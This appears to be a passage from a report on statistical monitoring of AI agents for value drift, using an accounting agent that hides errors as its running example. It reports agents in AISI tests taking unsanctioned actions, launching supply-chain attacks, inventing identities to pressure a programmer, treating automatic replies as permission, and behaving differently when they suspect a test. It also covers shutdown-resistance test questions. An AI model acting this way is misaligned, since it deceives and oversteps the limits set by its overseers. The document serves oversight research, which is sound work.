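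A change in the rate of hidden errors may not reflect a change in the system's values. Suppose the employer retrains the accounting agent on honest memos that happen to be three times as long as the old ones, and the rate drops from 5% to zero. The agent may have become honest, or it may have learned to write long memos that happen to mention the error. The auditor can investigate by asking for memos of a fixed length, or by retraining a copy of the agent on honest memos as short as the dishonest ones.

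The choice of questions also mattered. Rao and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but responded to openly harmful requests much as before. On StrongReject, a standard test of how models respond to harmful requests, they showed no strong sign of misalignment. Sampling thousands of answers to harmful requests would therefore have missed the change.

Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition in a model's internal numbers as it became misaligned. Rao and colleagues also looked for a warning sign inside the model by tracking the direction in which those numbers moved. In the first phase, they found a sudden turn at about step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases, the direction swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. Internal measurements might still give earlier warning than sampled answers,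 but this one did not do so here.

### A small test of drift without harmful data

Most of these experiments used data chosen to push a model in a particular direction. Clymer and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would drift without such a push, as their Alignment Drift Hypothesis predicts. In a quick test, they gave models emails in which honest or lawful conduct conflicted with self-preservation. In one email, a policy team asks for technical arguments against a law requiring off-switches for advanced AI. The model can give an honest assessment, or it can exaggerate the dangers to protect its freedom to operate.

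A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed little drift. When the researchers fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, its misalignment rose and then fell. They call the results mixed and inconclusive, and they don't know why the two models differed.

The second result matters for monitoring even without an explanation. An auditor who tested gpt-4o-mini only at the start and end of training could have missed most of the change. An auditor who tested it halfway and assumed the trend would continue would have predicted a growing problem, when in fact it later shrank. A rising rate is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the rate will keep rising.

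Clymer and colleagues also doubt the theory behind their hypothesis, which is that a system has many more ways to be misaligned than aligned, so random changes will tend to make it misaligned. Developers correct the misalignment they notice, so a drifting system would have to become misaligned in a way they don't notice. That is a rather specific condition, and the researchers see no obvious reason why random changes should lead to it. They point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers did not train to be honest or harmless, mostly produced benign reasoning.

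Their simulations show how monitoring could change the course of drift. In one, 10,000 agents drifted at different speeds while a test removed the misaligned agents it detected. The aligned share fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each further loss took longer than the one before. The decline slowed because the test removed the fast drifters first, but the test also left behind the misaligned agents it was bad at detecting.

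In another simulation, the training process used a detector's readings to correct the model. Each correction made the model more aligned but also made the detector slightly more lenient. Over time, the model could become substantially misaligned while the detector's readings still showed perfect alignment. When the researchers penalized distortion of the detector, the model stayed aligned. These are toy models, and their results depend on the numbers the researchers chose. But they suggest that if the employer retrains the accounting agent on the auditor's test cases, the auditor should keep a second set that is never used for training.

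### How a continuous rise fits between two checks

A rate rises continuously if it passes through every value between its old level and its new one. For monitoring purposes, it rises slowly if it stays at the intermediate values long enough for someone to measure them.

Under the two-option rule at temperature 1, the rate rises from 1% to 50% as the margin moves 4.6 logits. If the margin moves half a logit between checks, about nine checks fall in that range. If it moves two logits, two or three do. If it moves ten logits, there is less than an even chance that any check falls in the range, so the auditor will probably see the rate go directly from under 1% to over 50%.

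Suppose that a model's rate of malicious answers rises from 1% at step 14 to 47% at step 20, with the margin rising steadily by about 0.75 logits per step. These numbers are loosely modelled on the strong medical run of Park and colleagues, although they measured average scores rather than rates. Checks every two steps would show 1%, 4%, 17% and 47%, which is a clear trend. Checks at steps 10, 15 and 20 would show 0.05%, 2% and 47%. Checks every 500 steps would show none of the rise.

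The actual experiments differed just as widely in how often the researchers checked the models. The table's number of examples per step for Park and colleagues is an estimate that assumes a single pass through the data.

| Experiment | Training examples between checks | Examples during which most of the change took place | Checks during the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Value Drifts*, fine-tuning on WildChat, neutrality on immigration | 64,000 | at most 64,000 | none |
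| *Value Drifts*, DPO with contrasting answers, opinions on immigration | 3,200 | 12,800 to 16,000 | 3 or 4 |
| Park and colleagues, misaligned medical data, rise in malice by step 20 | about 36 | about 70 to 110 | 1 or 2 |
| Rao and colleagues, safe advice after risky advice, before matching answer length | 40 | at most 40 | none |

The table shows that the number of intermediate readings depends heavily on the spacing of the checks. Of the two experiments with no intermediate readings, one had the longest interval between checks and the other had one of the shortest. An auditor therefore can't call an interval short without knowing how fast the behaviour can change. The models, methods and behaviours differ too much for the table to show which kind of drift is fastest.

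Large changes often came early in training, so evenly spaced checks can miss the most important part. A developer could check after 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and then less often. In the medical runs, that schedule would have included a check at step 16, around the time malice appeared, and the next at step 32, well after it had become common. It is safer to save a copy of the model every few steps and go back to the saved copies if two checks disagree. Suppose the rate of hidden errors is near zero at one check and 60% at another, 512 steps later. If the developer saved a copy at every step and the rate rose only once, nine tests are enough to find where it passed 10%, each using the copy in the middle of the remaining interval.

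This search finds the rise only after it has happened, but during training that is usually soon enough. Nobody outside the company has used the later copies yet, and the developer can discard them and continue from an earlier one. The developer can also pause training while a test runs. Even a rise that takes only six steps leaves time to act if the developer has saved the copies and tests them before release.

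### From fine-tuning to drift in use

An agent at work doesn't pause while the auditor tests a copy of it, and discarding the copy doesn't undo decisions the agent has already made. The speeds measured in training also can't be converted into weeks of use. In the medical runs, the training data pushed the model steadily towards bad answers, whereas most of the accounting agent's notes concern suppliers and due dates and probably don't affect its honesty. Each new note may also have less effect as the notes accumulate. Drift through notes may therefore be much slower per entry than drift through fine-tuning, but none of these four studies measured it.

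The results apply most directly to updates, because an update often comes from this kind of training. Customers receive only the final copy, so only the provider could see a gradual rise. The WildChat and Alpaca results are the most relevant to updates, because those datasets changed the models' opinions even though nobody chose them for that purpose.

The studies provide more limited evidence about important decisions. Apart from the emails in the study by Clymer and colleagues, they tested models on opinions, made-up facts and general questions. Most of the models were small, and none had to carry out a long task in which honesty would cost its employer money. A fast shift in stated opinions doesn't prove that an agent's conduct would shift as fast, or at all.

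The employer of the accounting agent can still apply the method. While fine-tuning the agent on old accounts, it can save a copy every few steps and give each copy the overcharged invoice many times. To check for drift through memory, it can save the agent's notes every week and later run the agent with each version. If the rate of hidden errors has gone up, the employer can see from these runs whether it rose over several weeks or within one, and can restore the last good version. It will also have to recheck the accounts that the agent completed after that version was saved.

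## Choosing how many samples to take and when to raise an alarm

The longer a rise in hidden errors goes unnoticed, the more accounts the employer has to recheck. The auditor therefore wants an alarm that sounds soon after the error rate starts to climb but rarely sounds when it hasn't. These aims conflict, and the most direct way to do better on both is to take more samples.

Before the first monitoring results come in, the auditor should define the behaviour, fix the prompts and settings, measure a baseline, decide how large a rise matters, set the alarm level and plan the response to an alarm. Someone who picks the alarm level after seeing the counts can make almost any record look normal.

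### Defining the behaviour

With a usable definition, two people who read the same output give the same answer. If the definition is "the agent hides the error", they could disagree about a case where the agent books the overcharge under another heading and mentions it in a footnote. The auditor might instead count an error as hidden whenever the agent's memo doesn't state that the company owes the customer money.

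The choice of definition can change the rate a lot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often models cheat on its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counted any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that served the task's goal, and found attempts in 12.6% of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In later simulations, AISI looked for complete attacks on outside software projects, and the figure for the same model was 6.3%. The tests also differed, so the gap has more than one cause. An auditor could use either number as a baseline, as long as they never compare one with the other.

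### Fixing the prompts and settings

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine leading models on decisions such as whether to stop a chemical leak without permission. Rewording a scenario while keeping every relevant fact moved the rate at which a model made a given choice by up to 99 percentage points, and changing the temperature moved it by up to 48. An auditor who rewrites the test cases from one month to the next can't tell whether a shift in the results comes from the agent or the new wording.

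The agent's instructions matter just as much. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the AISI simulations, in which researchers gave models a hacking challenge and told them which networks they could attack. In the ten scenarios that most often led GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, to attack other targets, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. If an employer adds a similar sentence to the accounting agent's instructions, the rate of hidden errors could drop even though the model hasn't changed.

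The auditor should hold the model version, instructions, tools, temperature and amount of reasoning constant, changing only one at a time. The agent's stored notes should also stay constant unless the auditor is testing them.

A fixed set of cases should still be varied. Suppose the agent always hides the error in 1% of cases and never in the rest. An auditor who runs a single case 1,000 times has a 1% chance of finding the problem. With ten cases run 100 times each, the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 cases run once each, the auditor is almost certain to find it. All three designs use 1,000 samples, but repeated runs of one case are poor evidence about any other case. A few hundred cases with several runs each are a reasonable compromise, because the auditor can also use the repeats to tell whether the hidden errors come from many cases or from a handful.

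### Measuring the baseline and choosing the rise that matters

If the auditor sees one hidden error in 1,000 runs, the best estimate of the rate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval is about 0.003% to 0.56%. Twenty hidden errors in 20,000 runs give the same estimate with an interval of about 0.06% to 0.15%. Precision matters because the auditor will use this baseline rate to set the alarm. In the weekly design below, an alarm set for a baseline of 0.1% gives about five times as many false alarms if the true baseline is 0.15%.

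Sampling every case equally often can waste effort. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes sampling each case only until its estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten rounds of testing, this removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents an open-source tool, optstop, that works this way. For rare behaviours, the auditor should also set a minimum number of runs, because a few hundred runs without the behaviour look very stable but are still compatible with a rate of 0.1%.

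How large a rise the monitor needs to detect depends on the harm a rise would cause. If the agent handles 10,000 discrepancies a year, a rate of 0.1% means ten hidden errors a year and a rate of 1% means a hundred. If the employer can tolerate ten but not a hundred, the monitor needs to distinguish 0.1% from 1%, and detecting smaller rises is useful but not necessary.

### Setting a weekly alarm

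Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 trials a week. At the baseline rate, the agent hides an average of one error a week, although two or three would be unremarkable. An alarm set to sound at five or more hidden errors would sound falsely in about 0.4% of weeks, or roughly once in five years. If the true rate has risen to 1%, the average is ten a week and the alarm sounds in 97% of weeks. Smaller rises are harder to catch, and the alarm sounds in 56% of weeks at a true rate of 0.5% and in only 18% at 0.3%.

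| Alarm level | False alarms (true rate 0.1%) | Alarms at 0.3% | Alarms at 0.5% | Alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 events | 1.9% of weeks | 35% of weeks | 74% of weeks | 99% of weeks |
| 5 events | 0.4% | 18% | 56% | 97% |
| 6 events | 0.06% | 8% | 38% | 93% |
| 8 events | 0.001% | 1% | 13% | 78% |

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but misses more real rises, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Taking more samples reduces both errors. With 5,000 trials a week and an alarm at 12 events, false alarms occur in about 0.5% of weeks, and a true rate of 0.3% triggers the alarm in 82% of weeks. With 200 trials a week and an alarm at three events, even a rise to 1% triggers it in only 32% of weeks.

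False alarms also increase with the number of behaviours monitored. A provider that monitors 500 behaviours, each with a baseline rate of 0.1%, and raises an alarm at five events can expect about two false alarms a week. Staff who investigate two harmless alarms every week will probably start to ignore them. Raising the threshold to eight events reduces this to about one false alarm every four years, but a behaviour whose true rate has risen to 0.5% then triggers the alarm in only 13% of weeks.

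It is usually better to keep the sensitive alarm and retest whatever sets it off. In 5,000 fresh trials, a behaviour still at 0.1% produces about five events and one that has risen to 1% produces about fifty, so the provider is unlikely to confuse them. The provider needs this large sample only for the two or so behaviours that set off an alarm that week.

### Adding up evidence from one run to the next

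A weekly count can miss a cluster of hidden errors that spans two weeks. If the agent hides four errors at the end of one week and four at the start of the next, neither week reaches the threshold of five. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, avoids this by keeping a running total that the auditor updates after every trial.

The size of each update comes from comparing the two rates the auditor wants to tell apart. A hidden error is ten times as likely at 1% as at 0.1%, so each one adds the natural logarithm of ten, or 2.30. An honest report is slightly less likely at 1%, with a probability of 0.990 instead of 0.999, so each one subtracts 0.009. The procedure is as follows:

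1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each trial, add 2.30 if the agent hid the error and subtract 0.009 if it did not.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches 11.5.

A single hidden error raises the total to 2.30. After 100 honest reports, the total falls to about 1.40, and another hidden error then raises it to 3.70. Without a second error, the effect of the first disappears after about 254 honest reports. The alarm therefore responds to hidden errors that come close together. For example, six within about 260 trials would set it off, as would eight within about 770.

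The rule that the total can't fall below zero keeps a good record from hiding a later change. For an agent that stays at 0.1%, the total falls by an average of 0.0067 per trial, so without the rule it would be about −350 after a year of 1,000 trials a week. If the rate then rose to 1%, the total would take about 25,000 trials to get back to zero.

At a true rate of 1%, the total gains about 0.014 per trial on average and reaches 11.5 after roughly 820 trials. If the rate stays at 0.1%, false alarms are on average at least e^11.5 trials apart, or about 100,000, which takes nearly two years at 1,000 trials a week. That minimum holds for any pair of rates. For this pair, a closer calculation gives about 30 million trials, so the auditor can use a lower alarm level. A level of 6.8 reduces the delay to about 480 trials and produces a false alarm about once in 270,000 trials, which is about as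 often as the weekly count does.

The test quickly detects only rises close to the size the auditor designed it for. Its total climbs on average only if the true rate exceeds about 0.39%, so an agent at 0.3% could run for a very long time without triggering an alarm. A version designed to tell 0.1% from 0.3% would catch that agent, but would need nearly 9,000 trials on average to reach the same alarm level.

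### When a model does the counting

A person can't realistically read 1,000 memos a week, so the auditor will probably use a second language model as a judge. Suppose the judge recognises every hidden error but also flags 1% of honest reports by mistake. If the agent hides 0.1% of errors, the judge flags about eleven memos a week, ten of them wrongly, compared with ten if the agent hides none. The judge's mistakes therefore obscure the true rate, and an alarm at five events would sound in 98% of weeks.

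Subtracting the judge's known error doesn't solve the problem, because a small mistake in that error rate can double the estimate. If the judge flags 1.1% of memos and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the true rate is about 0.1%. If it wrongly flags only 0.9% of honest ones, the true rate is about 0.2%. The auditor would have to raise the alarm level to 21 flags to bring false alarms back to about 0.5% of weeks, and a real rise to 1% would then trigger the alarm in only about 43% of weeks.

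The easiest remedy is for a person to read the eleven flagged memos. This removes the false positives but can't reveal hidden errors that the judge missed. To estimate how many it misses, the auditor can add memos known to contain a hidden error and count how many the judge flags. If the judge catches only 70% of them, a true rate of 1% will look like 0.7%.

The judge can also become less reliable when the agent changes. Souly and colleagues used language models as judges and checked them against human review. The tools sometimes missed GPT-6 Astra's statements that its environment was simulated, because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models, and the researchers had to examine each message separately. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with planted memos after any update to the agent or the judge. If the judge has changed, the auditor can run the new version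 on last month's memos to see how much of a change in the rate comes from the judge.

### Changes that nobody thought to count

In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra most often went out of bounds, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always the same automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this message as permission. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever asked. Someone designing a monitor around those older models would have had no reason to count requests for permission or cases where the model treated an automatic message as approval.

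One way to notice such changes is to compare everything a system writes before and after some point. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from physics, where researchers use statistical methods to find abrupt changes, such as water turning to steam, without deciding in advance what to measure. Arnold and colleagues vary one setting in small steps, such as the stage of training, and generate many texts at each step. For every point between two steps, they pool the texts from a few steps on either side and ask how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from. The score is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap, and a peak marks an abrupt change.

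In a simple test, the researchers asked models whether a number was larger than 42 and varied the number. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the score peaked at 42, where the right answer changes. For models without instruction training, the score stayed flat, which suggests that they could not do the task. In another test, the prompt was just a number, and the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their software represents numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. A peak shows that the output changed abruptly, but the auditor still has to find out whether the cause is related to values.

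The method also needs the probability of each text under every setting, which a developer can compute but most customers can't. In the demonstration with numbers, the researchers generated more than 10,000 short outputs per setting.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for deployed models that needs only their answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. A small neural network then bets on the difference between the two sets of scores, using only what it has learned from earlier prompts. Its stake starts at one unit, grows when it predicts the difference correctly, and shrinks when it doesn't. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 units.

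If the models behave alike, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. By comparison, the weekly alarm at five events has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. The auditor can also set a tolerance, which works like a small charge on every bet, so the bettor profits only from differences larger than the auditor will accept.

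Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small open models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3, it detected even the altered copies closest to the original in almost 80% of trials, using at most 2,000 samples per trial. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of trials. It needed fewer samples to detect larger changes, often only hundreds of prompts.

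However, this test misses anything the scoring program doesn't capture. An accounting agent can hide an overcharge in polite language without changing its toxicity score. Both methods are also poor at detecting changes in rare behaviours. Suppose hidden errors rise from 0.1% to 1% and nothing else changes. Someone who reads one memo and guesses whether it dates from before or after the rise can be right at most 50.45% of the time, though a new standard greeting would make the same guess easy. Comparing whole distributions is therefore a good way to find common changes that nobody expected, but the auditor still needs to count rare behaviours directly if they would do serious harm.

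### AISI's counts from real and simulated attacks

AISI's records from 2026 show that a simple count can be hard to interpret. In July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and live internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a programmer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the programmer refused.

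Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval assumes that every run had the same chance of going wrong and that no run influenced another. AISI's breakdown by model contradicts the first assumption. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong (21%), compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 with the other five models. The combined rate therefore depends on how often AISI tested each model.

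The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and the interval understates the uncertainty. The task probably raised the count too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. OpenAI also reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

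Souly and colleagues later ran simulations comparing successive OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs with a complete attack: none for GPT-5.5, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, although they tested GPT-5.5 on fewer. Five runs of the same scenario are not independent. But even if all five always ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent results for each of the two newer models, chance would very rarely produce a gap of 23 points.

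The gap may still overstate how differently the models would act outside a simulation. GPT-6 Astra noted more often than its predecessors that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes used this to justify an attack. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the rise but can't say how much. They also switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

On the log-odds scale, 6.3% and 29.2% are 1.8 logits apart. The rate could jump that far between two checks because replacing a model, unlike gradually changing it, puts no version with a rate in between into use. GPT-6 Astra also had its own training, so the figures for the three models don't trace a single drift, and a line through them would poorly predict the next release's rate.

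A new model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI's simulations test for similar behaviour, but their results moved in the opposite direction, so an auditor who relied on either test alone would have been wrong about the other.

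Abilities can jump in the same way. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack, while GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 uninterrupted runs. The simulation tested skill rather than values, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. But a more skilful model can do more damage at the same rate of misbehaviour, so a rise in that rate that was tolerable in the old model may be too dangerous in the new one.

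When a provider offers a replacement model, the employer should therefore treat the old baseline as out of date. The employer can run the full set of test cases on the new model while the old one keeps working, and switch only if the results are acceptable. A weekly monitor that starts after the switch would detect the jump, but only after the new model had started handling real accounts.

### Leaving enough time to respond

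An alarm is useful only if there is enough time to confirm it, decide what to do, and do it before the behaviour becomes common or does serious harm. The time between the alarm and that point is the *lead time*.

In the running example at temperature 1, where the agent hides 0.1% of errors at the start and takes 69 weeks to reach 50%, the weekly alarm at five events has a better than even chance of sounding by week 11. The agent then hides only about 0.3% of errors, and 58 weeks remain before it hides half. At temperature 0.1, with the same starting rate, the alarm has an 87% chance of sounding by the end of the second week, but less than five weeks remain. If the employer needs six weeks to retrain, test and install a new version, the alarm leaves more than enough time at temperature 1 but too little at temperature 0.1.

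The employer can often shorten its response more easily than it can lengthen the warning. It can keep the last good version ready to restore, name the person who may take the agent out of service, and agree that the agent will issue no corrections without human approval while the auditor runs the 5,000 confirming trials. The response might then take a day, and even five weeks of warning would be more than enough.

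In the July incident at AISI, the response was fast but came after the first attempts at harm. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, the security team's general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. Nothing was monitoring the agents' actions as they ran. The behaviour wasn't especially rare. If each run had an independent 8% chance of including it, reading the records of nine finished runs would have given a better than even chance of finding a case.

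AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. Blocking matters because counting finished runs, even promptly, would have been too late for the first programmer an agent tried to deceive. If a single act can do serious harm, the warning has to come before the agent gets the chance to commit it, so the auditor has to collect the samples in simulations.

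## Judging decisions that are too rare to count

A monitor that counts bad choices needs enough of them to count. They can be scarce because the model rarely makes them or because it rarely faces the decision, and the two cases call for different methods.

### Exposure and rate

*Exposure* is how many times a system faces a given kind of decision in a period. Multiplying exposure by the rate of bad choices gives the average number of bad choices in that period. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model gives an average of one harmful answer a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any particular day. Over a 30-day month it would give about 30, or about 60 if the rate doubled, a difference that chance would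 almost never produce. A provider with this much exposure can track a rise in even a tiny rate, as long as it can tell harmful answers from its judge's false alarms.

The accounting agent's most important decisions may be too rare for its employer to detect a shift by counting them. Suppose the agent has to decide 20 times a year whether to tell the company's bank about a loss, and the company could lose its loan if the agent conceals even one. If the agent conceals 1% of losses, the chance that a year passes without a concealed loss is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The first concealed loss may be the harm that the monitor was supposed to prevent.

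An agent can drift far before such an event occurs. In the running example at temperature 1, the concealment rate starts at 0.1% and the margin rises by 0.1 logits a week. With 20 decisions a year, the agent has an even chance of having concealed a loss by about week 52. By then its rate is 16%, and 17 weeks later it will conceal half of all losses. The weekly test with 1,000 trials would more likely than not have raised the alarm by week 11. This comparison understates the employer's delay, because the employer still has to notice a loss that the agent is concealing.

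The model's provider could also count far more decisions than any one customer could. If 10,000 companies use the same model for the same task and together produce 200,000 decisions a year, a rate of 0.1% means 200 concealed losses. To count them, the provider would need access to its customers' accounts. It would also be combining results from agents with different instructions and notes, so one company's agent could change a great deal with little effect on the overall rate.

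### What a clean record can rule out

An employer with a clean record can calculate how high the rate could still be. Suppose the agent has made n decisions without concealing a loss. If its true rate is p and the decisions are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%, because any higher rate would produce so clean a record less than one time in twenty. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

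p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons, who may read of a complication rate of zero or may not yet have had a disaster with a procedure themselves. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30, but it is still close for 20 decisions, where it gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 14%.

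| Decisions without a concealed loss | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time needed at 20 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1 year |
| 60 | 5% | 3 years |
| 300 | 1% | 15 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 years |

Bounding the rate at 0.1% would thus take 150 years, and the result would be only an average over many versions of the agent, most of them long since replaced.

The rule also applies to parts of a record. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that a side effect that didn't appear in a drug's trials can still occur, and that researchers can apply the rule separately to age groups or to men and women. Perhaps only two of the agent's 20 losses were large enough to endanger the loan. The employer then has only two clean decisions about large losses, and these are compatible with any rate up to 78%.

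An upper bound is a poor estimate of the rate itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record with whatever else is known. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a *prior*, which assigns a weight to each possible rate before the data come in. Even priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 20 clean decisions, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 4.5%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.4%. If the employer already has evidence worth 1,000 trials with one concealed loss, its estimate starts at 0.1%, and the 20 clean decisions lower it only to 0.098%. That estimate depends almost entirely on the earlier evidence, so the earlier evidence needs to be reliable.

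The same paper warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds. For example, the agent might have 300 clean trials on each of ten kinds of decision. The rule bounds each rate at 1%, and adding the bounds suggests up to a 10% chance of a bad choice when the agent makes one decision of each kind. But if all ten rates were 1%, the 3,000 trials would almost certainly have included some bad choices. Together, the trials bound the sum of the ten rates at about 1%.

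Low exposure does make it practical for a person to check every decision. Reviewing 20 disclosures a year costs little compared with losing a loan. The reviewer needs the underlying accounts as well as the agent's letter to the bank, because they can't tell from the letter alone whether the agent left out a loss.

### Staging the decision many times

The employer can present the agent with 3,000 invented or reconstructed losses in a simulation instead of waiting 150 years for that many real ones. If the agent discloses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its concealment rate in the staged cases is 0.1%. At that rate, 20 real decisions a year would carry a 2% chance of at least one concealed loss, so an employer who can't accept that risk needs more runs or a human check.

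The bound applies to real decisions only if the agent treats a staged case like a real one. Suppose it recognises 90% of staged cases as tests and always behaves well in those. A real rate of 1% then looks like 0.1%, and 3,000 runs produce about three concealed losses instead of 30. If it recognises every test, the runs produce none. Increasing the number of runs to 30,000 would not help, because more runs reduce only random error.

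Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss the extreme case of a model that looks for clues about whether it is still in training and behaves well only during training. In an approach they suggest but did not try, a tester would draw inputs from a range so wide that every situation the model could meet in use has at least a small probability of appearing, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour over the whole range. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, or the model would meet it by accident.

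Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations. A rate measured in staged tests can therefore be too high or too low.

The employer can check its simulation against a decision that the agent often faces in real work. If the agent handles 10,000 small discrepancies a year, the employer can stage a few thousand more and compare how often the agent makes each choice in the real and staged cases. A large gap would show that the agent treats staged cases differently. Similar rates would be encouraging, although a staged letter to the bank may contain giveaways that a staged invoice doesn't. Reusing real records with the names and amounts changed probably leaves fewer giveaways than inventing a company.

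### Forecasting from the ten riskiest cases

Staged cases differ in how likely they are to lead the agent astray. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast what will happen over many more queries than anyone has tested. Their method starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query produces the behaviour, and works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
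2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the queries scored at least as high. With 1,000 queries, that is 1 in 1,000 for the top score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, plotted against the scores.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. The score at that point, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

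The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with the regular way language models' errors shrink during training, so the main support for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

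For the accounting agent, suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 staged losses has an elicitation probability of 1%, the tenth riskiest has 0.1%, and the eight in between lie on the line connecting them. The natural logarithm of 0.1% is −6.9 and that of 1% is −4.6, so each tenfold drop in the share of cases at least that risky brings the logarithm one third closer to zero. Extending the line gives 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 cases and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000, well above the 1% maximum among the tested cases.

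Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, because they could calculate it directly from the model's scores.

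The forecasts missed the true probability by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The ten-score method came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. If the average of 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

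A model can give the same information in many ways, so checking for one fixed sentence misses other wordings. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query and checked each for a key term. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

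Another set of tests is closer to the accounting agent's situation, because the users meant no harm. The researchers generated 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company gives a model for work such as legal advice or sales. Under these instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions, where one option gave it more power, protected it from being switched off or let it copy itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks it to choose between analysing data for existing policies and creating new policies. In another, it can accept or resist a temporary shutdown.

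For the riskiest system prompt on each question, the forecast probability was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no system prompt in the sample had pushed the unwanted option above 50%, the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that would push it above 50% were off by an average of about a factor of ten. The researchers caution that the questions were few and artificial, and that a model's choice between two printed options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

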